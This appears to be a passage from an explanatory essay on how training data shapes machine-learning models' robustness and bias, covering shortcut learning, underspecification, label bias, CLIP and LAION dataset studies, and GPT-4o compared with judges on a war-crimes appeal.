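A deployed model affects the records that engineers later use to retrain it. Hardt and Recht observe that crime is recorded only where there is policing. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past patrols concentrated on the east, so the records show 60 offences there and 40 in the west. If the police divide their patrols 60 to 40 and find offences in proportion, next year's records will again show 60 and 40, which seems to confirm the original split. If they instead send 80% of patrols to the district with more recorded crime, the skew will grow to 80 and 20, even though the two districts still have the same amount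 of crime.

At the college, the feedback loop corrects only overestimates. If a model trained on first-year marks overestimates some kind of applicant, those applicants are admitted and fail, and their marks correct the model, but applicants it underestimates are never admitted and so have no marks to correct it with. The feedback is even stronger for a model trained on admission decisions once its own decisions become the labels. The admission rate for a group that the panel admitted 45% of the time drops to zero in the first round and stays there.

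*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a related loop that can make a model depend more and more on the majority. For example, a dictation program that often misunderstands a regional accent will lose users who have that accent, so its next training set will contain fewer of their recordings.

The college could break its loop by admitting a few applicants at random. Its 8,000 marks are only as informative about the whole pool as 11 random ones, so even 100 random admissions would add a great deal of information. However, some places would then go to people who will probably fail.

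### Shortcuts

Larger datasets do not remove brittleness either. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position instead of shape.

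A model could classify the training pictures correctly by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also work on any test set with the same arrangement, so such a test can't distinguish them. Adding a few hundred pictures with the stars elsewhere would help more than adding a million with the stars in the same corners, which would not help at all.

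Real shortcuts are seldom this perfect. Most photographs of cows show them on grass, and networks trained on such photographs often failed to recognise a cow on a beach. Suppose 99 of every 100 cows in a training set stand on grass. Increasing the set from 10,000 cows to a million raises the number of cows elsewhere from 100 to 10,000, but training minimises the average error, and their weight in that average is still 1%. The 10,000 exceptions still give a large model more to learn from. This may partly explain why larger models trained on more data have become less brittle, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular shortcut will disappear.

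The same arithmetic can hurt a small group of people. If a group makes up 2% of the data, the model's errors on that group add little to the average loss, so a model can score well by fitting the majority even if it does badly on everyone else.

Training tends to favour simple shortcuts because gradient descent tends to find simple functions, and the usual classification loss does little to make a network learn other predictors once it has found a good one. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and then relied on how common pneumonia was there.

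Designers can block a shortcut they know about. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every part of a picture, would not have learned the positions of the stars. Researchers sometimes look for unknown shortcuts by training a model on inputs from which nobody could work out the answer. Paullada and colleagues describe models that did well on tests of reading and argument even though part of each question was missing. The models used clues that came largely from the habits of the people who wrote and labelled the examples.

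### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Even if a good solution fits the data, training may return a worse one that fits equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score about the same on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

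An epidemic is a simple example. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately. With β = 0.3 and D = 10 the growth rate is 0.2 a day, and with β = 0.7 and D = 2 it is also 0.2. In the standard model, however, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. More precise early counts would not show which case is right, so researchers would need other evidence, such as a study of how long patients stay infectious.

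To look for the same problem in large networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. The classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The researchers also tested a larger model that had first been trained on 300 million images. It was far more accurate, and its standard deviation on pixelated images was 0.8 points. On images with altered contrast, though, its standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the smaller model. So more data and a bigger model raised accuracy but did not consistently reduce the variation between seeds.

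Newer evidence on scale is mixed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how far word predictions differ between language models trained identically except for the random seed. Late in training, larger models became more alike, while small ones never did, and agreement was weakest on rare words. Scale may therefore remove some of the arbitrary differences between models, but it need not remove their faults, since two models can agree because both have learned the same shortcut.

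*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found that six speech models trained with different random seeds differed by only 0.04 percentage points in word error rate on new recordings from the collection used for training, but by 8.57 points on recordings from a different collection. The model that did best on the first collection did worst on the second. The performance gap between accents also changed with the seed, but nearly all of that change followed the model's overall accuracy, so it is poor evidence that some seeds make a model particularly biased against an accent.

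### Does removing a fault cost flexibility?

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, where a model needs the fault to get the best possible test score. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. The doctor may know things that the photograph doesn't show, so a model that ignores the ink will do worse on marked photographs than one that uses it. If all brittleness were of this kind, models trained in the same way should share the same defects. The large differences between random seeds indicate that, for some faults, training could have produced a better model with the same test score.

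The stronger version of the claim about flexibility is that every model without a given fault handles fewer cases well than a model with it. A single model that lacks the fault and handles just as many cases well is enough to refute the claim for that fault. Establishing the claim requires showing that the feature behind the fault also carries information about the right answer that no other feature supplies.

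An experiment on gender stereotypes partly tested whether reducing bias makes a model less accurate. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. When the test sentences paired a pronoun with an occupation, the correlation between the models' predictions and the actual share of women in the occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Accuracy had almost no relation to the strength of this correlation. Versions with a weaker stereotype were therefore not measurably less accurate on this task, but every version had some stereotype, so the experiment can't show whether removing it entirely would reduce accuracy.

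*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) proves that training on biased labels with suitable weights can be equivalent to training on correct labels, if the bias has a certain mathematical form. Of 100 qualified B applicants, the panel admitted 60 and rejected 40. If the college counts each admission six times, the balance becomes 360 to 40, which matches group A's 90% admission rate. Suppose the panel admitted 70% of the B applicants with a diploma and 50% of those without. Multiplying the odds by six raises these rates to 93% and 86%, so the model still learns that a diploma counts in an applicant's favour. A small drawback is that the weights slightly change the mix of applicants on which the model trains.

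The correction depends on knowing that 90% is the right rate for group B, which can't be determined from the files. It also assumes that the panel marked down B applicants to the same degree with and without a diploma. If the panel distrusted diplomas only when B applicants held them, what the model learned about diplomas is also biased, and a single weight for the whole group won't correct that.

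Blum and Stangl reach a similar result without choosing weights. They require equal opportunity, which means the model must accept the same share of positively labelled people in both groups. The model can no longer reject all of group B unless it rejects all of group A, which would cause too many errors if group A is large. Under their assumptions, the constrained model is the most accurate possible on the true labels, so fairness and accuracy improve together. But they assume that equal shares of both groups deserve a positive label and that the labels are not too noisy. They accept that the shares may differ in some settings, where common measures of fairness can conflict.

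Some apparent trade-offs between fairness and accuracy come from testing on biased labels. Suppose the panel admitted only 40% of the qualified B applicants, though 90% deserved a place. A model that rejects them all matches the panel's decisions 60% of the time, and one that admits them all matches 40% of the time. Switching from the first model to the second therefore lowers accuracy by 20 points when measured against the panel's decisions, but raises it from 10% to 90% when measured by who deserved a place.

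Background and context are harder to separate from a model's abilities than a cue such as the metal token. The token carries no information about a patient's lungs, so a program for use in new hospitals loses nothing of value by ignoring it. Grass, however, is evidence that a blurred brown shape is a cow, and people also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings. A model that never used the background would avoid the mistake on the beach but make new ones in fog, where shapes are harder to make out. A language model that had never learned that most nurses are women could not answer a question about the nursing workforce. The model errs when it uses that fact to interpret a pronoun whose meaning is already clear from the sentence. Filtering such facts out of the training data would prevent their misuse but also remove the knowledge, whereas a model that learned when to rely on them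 could keep it.

In other cases the information is accurate, but there is still good reason not to use it. Hardt and Recht imagine an employer who can perfectly forecast the hours each applicant will work over the next five years. Hiring by this forecast disadvantages people who are likely to take parental leave, even if the employer never looks at their sex. This employer already has an exact measure of what it set out to predict, unlike a health programme that predicts patients' costs instead of their illness and could look for a better label. Disregarding the hours lost to parental leave would make the forecast of hours worked less accurate. Whether to accept that loss depends on what the employer owes to people who take the leave it offers, which more data cannot determine.

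## Studies that vary the training data

The most direct way to find out which of a model's abilities and faults come from its data is to retrain it on different data and keep everything else the same. This is expensive for large models, so many researchers instead compare models that others have already released. This lets them study far more models, but the models differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what caused a difference in behaviour.

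Much of this research uses image-text models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web. CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves a picture's embedding closer to its own caption's embedding and further from those of the other captions in the same batch. A user can then sort photographs of animals by writing captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the model matches each photograph to the caption with the closest embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no extra training for the task.

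### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected by closely following the original procedure. CLIP models lose about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated the reason for this difference in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

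A model that does better on the ordinary test usually does better on a changed one too, so they compared models with the same ordinary accuracy. They fitted a function, β, that predicts an ImageNet model's accuracy on the changed test from its accuracy on the ordinary one. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

effective robustness = accuracy on changed test − β(accuracy on ordinary test)

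Suppose ImageNet models that score 75% on the ordinary test typically score 63% on the changed one. A CLIP model that scores 75% and 69% on these tests has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points.

CLIP differed from earlier models in the size and source of its training set, its use of captions instead of fixed labels, its loss function and the option of rewording the captions at test time. To isolate the effect of the captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained CLIP models on these captions and ordinary classifiers on the labels of the same photographs. Both kinds of model had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the CLIP training from the text network of OpenAI's finished model raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

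The researchers also removed the language from a dataset that does make CLIP robust, YFCC-15M, which contains about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. They trained a network on the photographs alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions, and its effective robustness was similar. Captions therefore seem to help indirectly, by letting engineers use a wide range of unlabelled photographs.

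The loss function and the wording of the captions made little difference. Models trained on ImageNet with similar loss functions had little or no effective robustness. In more than a hundred experiments with different wordings, any gain was no larger than that from mixing in random guesses, which narrows the gap between the two tests by lowering both scores.

To rule out dataset size, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier studies in which training on random subsets changed a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. A random subset has the same mix of pictures as the whole, so this result fits the theory that more examples of the same kind don't remove a shortcut. A model trained on more pictures still makes fewer mistakes on both tests, which matters to users, but effective robustness doesn't count this improvement.

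That leaves the choice of photographs as the main cause. Fang and colleagues credit the greater diversity of CLIP's training data, but they didn't vary diversity on its own, and YFCC-15M differs from ImageNet in other ways.

### Adding a second source

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model trained on two sources is more robust than one trained on either alone. They used six collections of 5 to 15 million captioned pictures, including ones from Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo company Shutterstock. When they trained the same type of CLIP model on each collection, no source was best on every test. The Shutterstock models did best on black-and-white sketches, while the Reddit models were the most robust on objects photographed from unusual angles. Carefully curated sources such as Wikipedia did not always beat sources with little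 filtering.

The researchers then trained models on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, a collection of web pictures. The effective robustness of these models fell between that of models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone. It still fell in between when they used all 30 million pairs, so mixing the sources diluted the robustness of the better one. As the researchers changed the proportions, robustness moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's, without the jump seen in the regression experiments, where models trained on enough tasks switched to a general method. Six sources may be too few to produce such a jump.

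A mixture may still be sensible for someone who doesn't know what kind of pictures the model will be used on, since it avoids the worst result on each test. But an engineer who adds a fairer or more varied source to a poor one shouldn't expect the model to reflect only the better source.

### Common and rare categories

Web collections also cover some categories far more than others. When Fang and colleagues sorted YFCC-15M by ImageNet category, the largest category had 280,351 pictures and the smallest had one. An ordinary classifier trained on such data predicts the common categories too often. CLIP does this less. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used controlled training runs to find out why.

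CLIP favours common categories less than an ordinary ImageNet classifier does, partly because its training compares each picture with fewer categories at a time. The ordinary classifier chooses among all 1,000 categories at every step, while CLIP compares a picture only with the captions in its batch. A batch of 1,024 pictures from the captioned ImageNet photographs covers about 600 categories. When the picture shows something rare, some of the common categories are therefore missing, and training does less to favour them. Wen and colleagues gave an ordinary classifier a random subset of the categories at each step, which reduced its preference for common categories to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple captions. With around 100 categories per step, its accuracy also improved.

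This result is evidence against the stronger version of the claim about flexibility and faults, because the change reduced a skew the model had learned from the data and also made the model more accurate. But the skew was towards common objects, and the experiment didn't test whether the same method reduces unfairness to people.

With the number of pictures held at about 450,000, models trained on categories of extremely uneven size were more biased towards the common ones than models trained on more even categories. More varied pictures within each category, more descriptive captions and larger random samples all reduced the bias. The larger samples also raised accuracy. Increasing the sample size doesn't raise effective robustness, but it did reduce this bias, perhaps because a larger sample has more pictures of each rare object.

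### What the labellers were asked

The labels in these experiments described what a picture showed. Many systems have to decide whether something breaks a rule, and developers often train them on descriptive labels collected for another purpose. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this practice matters, and Zewe describes their study in *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*.

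The researchers built four datasets around imaginary policies, one of which was an apartment building's ban on aggressive dogs. One group of participants described each item without knowing the policy, for instance by saying whether the dog in a photograph looked aggressive. If they said yes, the researchers counted the photograph as a violation. Another group read the policy and decided whether each item broke it. The first group's descriptions led to significantly more violation labels than the second group's judgments. The average difference between the groups' labels ranged from 8% for a dress code to 20% for the dogs.

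The researchers then trained one model on each kind of label. The model trained on descriptions was less accurate at judging violations and predicted too many of them. It did even worse on items that people disagreed about. Balagopalan suggests that people may be more lenient when they know they are applying a rule, but the study did not test why the answers differed.

This is a form of label bias that can arise even when labellers are unprejudiced and describe what they see honestly. At the college, one person might record whether an applicant's work history has "unexplained gaps", and an engineer might later treat every "yes" as a reason to reject. An officer who knew what the answer was for might have overlooked a gap of two months. Asking labellers the question the model will answer fixes the problem and makes the model more accurate at that task, but it means paying for new labels. The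 researchers also proposed training first on the cheaper descriptive labels and then on a small number of real judgments, but had not yet tested this.

### The same language model on different text

Larger models fit their data more closely, so they might also absorb more of its prejudice. Ali, Panda and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) with BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. They trained twelve models for 8,000 steps each. The models came in four sizes, from 11 million to 110 million weights, and they trained each size separately on English Wikipedia, on text from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), and on both in alternation.

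To measure gender stereotypes, they used sentences such as "she is a nurse" and compared the probability of each pronoun with its probability when the occupation was hidden:

gap = log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he)

Here p is the pronoun's probability with the occupation visible, and π is its probability with the occupation hidden. If "nurse" triples the probability of "she" and halves that of "he", the gap is log 6, or about 1.8. A gap of zero means the occupation changes both pronouns' probabilities by the same factor.

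The gaps across 28 occupations grew slightly with model size when the training text was Wikipedia. They shrank with size on Common Crawl and showed no consistent trend on the mixture. The researchers found that masculine pronouns appear with "professor" and "teacher" significantly more often in Wikipedia than in Common Crawl, which may explain the difference.

They also asked the models to complete sentences about some 50 groups, such as "Muslim people are ...", and measured how negative the most likely words were. Larger models generally did worse whatever text they were trained on, and models trained on Common Crawl did worst overall. Common Crawl also contains more negative sentences about most of these groups. Still, neither source was better in every respect, because Wikipedia's editors had removed much of the abuse but the larger models trained on it had stronger gender stereotypes.

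The differences in gender gaps were small, and each combination of size and text had only one model. Some of the trend could therefore be due to the random seed, which made a large difference to stereotyping in the 100 versions of BERT that D'Amour and colleagues tested. The direction of these trends also may not hold for current models, which are far larger.

Ali and colleagues then trained all the models further to detect toxic comments. Larger models wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences, and their error rates for different groups were closer together, whichever text the models were first trained on. But every model still wrongly flagged sentences containing "gay", "queer" or "homosexual" unusually often. The researchers think these words appear too often in the toxic examples used for the extra training. If so, cleaning the original text would do little to reduce these errors.

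### From 400 million pairs to two billion

The non-profit LAION published a dataset of 400 million captioned web images and later a second, LAION-2B, with about 2.3 billion images and English captions. Other engineers have trained the same model designs on both, so researchers can compare the results without training models themselves.

In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) first used a program to detect hateful, targeted or aggressive language in 3.2 million captions from the smaller collection and 12.8 million from the larger. It flagged 0.30% of the first sample and 0.34% of the second. The researchers estimated that the relative increase was at least 12%, after allowing for chance error in both samples. But the collections differed in filtering as well as size. LAION keeps a pair only if an existing CLIP model rates the picture and caption as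 similar enough, and the threshold was lower for the larger collection (0.28 instead of 0.3).

They then tested models on 597 photographs of faces from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and has a neutral expression. Each model had to choose one of eight labels for each face: "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". A large model trained on LAION-400M labelled 14% of the Black men "criminal". A model of the same design trained on LAION-2B labelled 77% of them "criminal", though it was slightly more accurate on ImageNet (75.4%, compared with 73.9%).

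*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with 14 models, found the opposite trend in smaller models. The table combines results from both studies.

| Model | Group | "Criminal", trained on LAION-400M | "Criminal", trained on LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 (151 million weights) | Black men | 99% | 80% |
| ViT-B-32 | Latino men | 98% | 51% |
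| ViT-B-16 (150 million weights) | Black men | 89% | 49% |
| ViT-B-16 | White men | 63% | 27% |
| ViT-L-14 (428 million weights) | Black men | 14% | 77% |

With the smaller dataset, ViT-B-32 labelled nearly every Black man "criminal", while ViT-L-14 gave few of them that label. With the larger dataset, the two models were almost equally bad. A falling rate can also mislead. For ViT-B-16, the share of Black men labelled "criminal" fell by 40 points, but the share of white men given that label fell by 36, so the gap between them shrank only from 26 points to 23.

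These percentages don't measure how often a model would call somebody a criminal in ordinary use. Seven of the eight labels were offensive, and there was no neutral alternative such as "man". The photographs are also so alike that a small shift in the embedding of "criminal" could change the answer for many faces. Each comparison used one training run per dataset, so the random seed may account for part of the change. Still, the results show that a much larger dataset can leave a serious fault in place or make it worse while overall accuracy improves.

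Larger datasets may also make models more like people in undesirable ways. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied the tendency to judge a person's character from their face. The more data an image-text model had trained on, the more closely its pattern of judgments resembled that of people. This fits the theory that more examples make a model behave more like people.

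### How much of the bias can the data predict?

To connect a model's bias to particular features of its data, researchers need to know who appears in the training pictures. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic tools to find about 200 million people in the collection and label their apparent gender and ethnicity. About 42% appeared to be men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed. In pictures whose captions contained crime-related words, the share of men was 57% higher than in the collection as a whole. The share of people who appeared Black was 51% higher, and the share who appeared Middle Eastern was three times as high.

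The ethnicity labels are much less certain than the gender labels. Two people who checked a sample often disagreed with each other about ethnicity, and the program's labels differed from theirs about as often.

The researchers then took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they took the pictures with that word in the caption that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They compared this share with how much closer the word's embedding was to pictures of women than to pictures of men in CLIP models trained on the collection. A straight line relating the two measures explained between 57% and 71% of the variation between words, depending on which photographs represented the two genders. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, trained on a related collection, a straight line explained about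 64%. Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that 60–70% of gender bias can be predicted from how often words and genders occur together.

This percentage describes how well the data predict which words lean towards men or women, and by how much relative to other words. It doesn't mean that balancing the data would remove 60–70% of the bias. If a model exactly doubled every skew in its data, the line would explain 100% of the variation, even though half of each resulting skew would come from the model's amplification.

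The remaining 30–40% may come from indirect links, since a word can pick up an association from other words that often appear beside it. The training process or errors in the labels may also contribute. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line added only one to three percentage points. The results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white.

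### Two large comparisons with opposite conclusions

Filtering training data can make a model more accurate, but the results of two large comparisons seem to conflict on whether it increases or reduces bias. Both comparisons used publicly available models, but they measured different things.

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, applied 26 embedding association tests to 131 CLIP models. These tests are modelled on a psychological test of how quickly people link groups with good or bad words. The computer version uses the similarity between embeddings instead of reaction time. For each item w, such as the name of a flower, it calculates

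s(w) = average similarity to pleasant items − average similarity to unpleasant items

and then compares two groups of items, X and Y:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s across both groups

If the average s is 0.05 for flowers and −0.03 for insects, and the standard deviation is 0.05, then d is 1.6, which means flowers are strongly associated with pleasantness. Other tests compare European Americans with African Americans, young people with old people, and women with men.

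Ghate and colleagues used a regression to predict d from a model's training data, design and size. Only the choice of training dataset had a significant effect. The strongest associations appeared in models trained on DFN, a family of datasets for which a neural network selected pairs that help a model perform well. The researchers concluded that filtering for performance tends to increase bias.

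Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, studied 194 models and found that curated training data was associated with less reliance on shortcuts. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever subgroup a model handles worst. In one of their tests, CelebA, models classify whether a celebrity has blonde hair, and the hardest group is usually blonde men. In the other, UrbanCars, models classify a car as a city or country type. Its designers pasted cars onto city or country backgrounds beside objects such as traffic lights and cows, giving eight combinations of car, background and object. A model that relies on the background will misclassify a country car, such as a pickup truck, on a city street.

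The table shows both studies' results. Ghate and colleagues report one figure for each family of datasets, measured relative to a collection called CC12M. The other columns give averages for particular datasets in those families.

| Dataset | Association strength relative to CC12M (whole family) | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFN-5B | 0.61 | 83% | 86% | 77% |
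| DFN-2B | 0.61 | 80% | 73% | 63% |
| CommonPool-1B | 0.40 | 54% | 53% | 62% |
| DataComp-1B | 0.36 | 77% | 81% | 62% |
| LAION-400M | 0.33 | 67% | 79% | 60% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 0.31 | 69% | 75% | 48% |

The DFN family has the strongest associations, and DFN-5B has the best worst-group accuracy in the table, which is possible because the two measurements concern different faults. The association tests measure links between kinds of people or things and pleasantness, whether or not these links affect a decision. Worst-group accuracy reflects mistakes on a particular task, and UrbanCars involves no people. A filter that keeps pictures with accurate captions could help a model recognise a truck in any setting without changing which people appear in pleasant pictures.

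The evidence that filtering increases *social* bias is also weaker than it first appears, because the regression combined tests on social groups with tests on flowers, insects, musical instruments and weapons. The non-social tests produced the strongest associations, and models with better overall performance scored higher on them (correlations between 0.44 and 0.82). Most people would agree with a model that links pleasantness more strongly with flowers than with insects. For race, the correlation with performance was significantly positive only when the test used pictures alone (0.35). For age, there was no clear relationship. On two of the gender tests, better-performing models had weaker associations between women and pleasantness. Part of DFN's high score may therefore come from learning ordinary associations better, and the pooled figure can't show how much.

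Ghate and colleagues count CommonPool as filtered, while Sarridis and colleagues treat it as the unfiltered pool from which DataComp was selected. If CommonPool is unfiltered, filtering coincided with slightly weaker associations for these two datasets, contrary to the general conclusion.

Sarridis and colleagues attribute their most striking figure, a 25-point gap on UrbanCars, to curation alone. Models trained on the curated dataset DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on their worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. But DFNDR-2B also involved a step beyond filtering, called dataset reinforcement, and the averages don't control for the models' designs. The filtered DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B, which come from the same pool, both score 62.0% on UrbanCars. On CelebA, however, DataComp-1B scores 28 points higher. Curation may therefore help with one shortcut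 but not another.

### What a correlation across models can hide

Sarridis and colleagues compared models of different sizes that had the same training data and otherwise matching designs. On CelebA, the larger model had a lower worst-group accuracy in 16 of 26 comparisons, with an average loss of 0.6 points over all 26. On UrbanCars, the comparisons split almost evenly, but the larger models lost 4.2 points on average. Across all 194 models, those with more weights tended to have a higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA, with a rank correlation of 0.48. Larger models often have better training data, higher-resolution pictures and more recent designs, any of which could produce this correlation even if size itself did not reduce bias.

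Correlations with dataset size need the same caution. Larger datasets were associated with better worst-group accuracy on both tests (correlations of 0.57 and 0.41), but people who collect billions of pictures may also filter them more carefully and train on them for longer. The 194 models are also not independent evidence, because they share only 24 datasets, and any peculiarity in one dataset will affect every model trained on it.

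Comparing released models can still show that a fault is avoidable. Two of the models have almost identical accuracy on ImageNet, 83.1% and 83.0%. On UrbanCars, the first gets 86.4% right in its worst group and the second only 31.2%. The first also does better on CelebA. A model can therefore recognise a thousand kinds of object without relying heavily on scenery. ImageNet accuracy covers only part of flexibility, though, and the first model still makes mistakes when the scenery is misleading.

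### Rebalancing the data

Once researchers know that a word appears mainly with one group, they can change the proportions. Suppose a collection has 10,000 pictures captioned "sailor", of which 9,000 show men and 1,000 show women. Keeping only 1,000 of each removes the imbalance but discards 8,000 pictures and the information they contain about ships, weather and uniforms. Repeating each picture of a woman nine times during training keeps everything, but the collection still has only 1,000 different pictures of female sailors, and the model may memorise their details. Adding new pictures of female sailors would avoid both problems, if researchers can find enough of them.

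Balancing gets harder as the number of features grows. Two genders and seven ethnic groups make 14 combinations, and for most words some of these will have few pictures or none. Girrbach and colleagues collected labels that would make such an experiment possible on LAION-400M, and they suggest retraining on rebalanced data as a next step.

Rebalancing also corrects only the imbalances that engineers choose to measure. MetaCLIP evens out how often different concepts appear in the captions, but a dataset with similar numbers of trucks and sports cars can still show most of the trucks in the countryside. In Sarridis and colleagues' results, models trained on MetaCLIP-400M are slightly more accurate on ImageNet than those trained on LAION-400M, but their average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars is 13 points lower. These models vary widely, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

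Another approach is to remove information about groups. In CC12M, a collection with some of the weakest associations in Ghate and colleagues' study, the compilers replaced people's names in the captions with the word "person". Ghate and colleagues suspect that this helped, but they couldn't separate its effect from that of the collection's other features. The drawback is that a model can't learn to recognise a public figure whose name never appears.

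### What filters remove by mistake

Filters often discard more than their designers intend. Fang and colleagues tried a filter that keeps only pictures with English captions. About 90% of the captions in their ImageNet collection were in English, but the filter removed 21% of the picture-caption pairs, so at least half of the discarded captions were probably English. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 31.5% to 26.5%. When the captions were only titles, the filter removed more than half of the data and accuracy fell from 26.2% to 15.7%. They concluded that cleaner captions did not make up for the lost pictures.

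Toxicity filters can remove too much text by or about particular groups of people. In their study of hateful captions, Birhane and colleagues cite research in which programs trained to detect abuse flagged tweets in African-American English substantially more often than other tweets. Engineers who used such a program to clean training text would remove a larger share of that dialect, leaving a language model fewer examples to learn it from. The toxicity detectors that Ali and colleagues trained would also wrongly remove harmless sentences about gay people. The filtered text might contain less abuse, but also less ordinary conversation by and about the people the filter was meant to protect. These studies measured the detectors' mistakes, not the effect on a model trained on the filtered text, so we can't tell from them how much ability the model would lose.

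Filters that use an older model have a related weakness. LAION's method keeps a picture if an existing CLIP model scores its caption as a good enough match. A correct caption may get a low score if it describes a festival or garment that was rare in the older model's training data, and the new model would then have the same gap in coverage. Yet according to Nguyen and colleagues, new CLIP models trained on data selected in this way were more robust to some changes in the pictures than the model that did the filtering.

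A model trained on filtered data can perform well on average and still do poorly for some groups. *DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways of selecting image-text data, tested its best models trained on filtered data on photographs of faces. The models misclassified 21% of Black men, 19% of East Asian men and 17% of Southeast Asian men as women. The faces in the training pictures had been blurred for privacy, which may have contributed to the errors. Only a comparison with the same models trained on unfiltered data could show whether filtering caused them.

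Instead of removing text, engineers can add text from a better-moderated source. Ali and colleagues suggest combining Wikipedia with web pages. Their mixed models produced completions about social groups that were less negative than those of the Common Crawl models but more negative than those of the Wikipedia models. This resembles the dilution that Nguyen and colleagues found with pictures. Nguyen and colleagues also found that averaging the outputs of two models trained on separate sources gave about the same effective robustness as training a single model on both. Engineers can therefore estimate how robust a model trained on a mixture will be before training it, at least for the changes in pictures that the study tested.

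## Models and human judges deciding the same cases

To compare a model's decisions with those of the people whose work it might do, researchers can give it the file of a case that people have already decided. Posner and Saran did this with two experiments that other researchers had run on US federal judges. In both, most of the models followed the written law more closely than the judges did.

Legal scholars call this way of deciding formalism. A formalist applies the established legal rules whatever the result. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to policy, their own moral views or sympathy for one side. Many realists think this is often for the best, because written law never covers every case.

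### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 federal judges an appeal that closely followed a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding war crimes because he supported the army that committed them. The question was whether the law requires such aid to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Some judges received an earlier, non-binding ruling that it doesn't, which favours upholding the conviction, and others received one that it does, which favours reversing it.

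The researchers also varied the defendant. One was a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, and the other was a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 percentage points. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's character.

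Spamann and Klöhn later ran the same experiment on 91 law students to see whether students could stand in for judges, and concluded that they could not (abstract reprinted in Open Legal Blog Archive, 2023). In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o each of the four versions of the case 25 times. The trial judgment was too long for the model, so it worked from its own summaries. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the reported differences.

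| Who decided | Precedent for upholding | Precedent for reversing | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 judges | 65% | 86% | 56% | 93% |
| 91 students | 92% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| GPT-4o (100 runs) | 98% | 76% | 90% | 84% |

The gap between the judges' last two figures is 37 points instead of 45. Posner and Saran used corrected data, in which Spamann and Klöhn had changed three votes that contradicted the judges' own written reasons.

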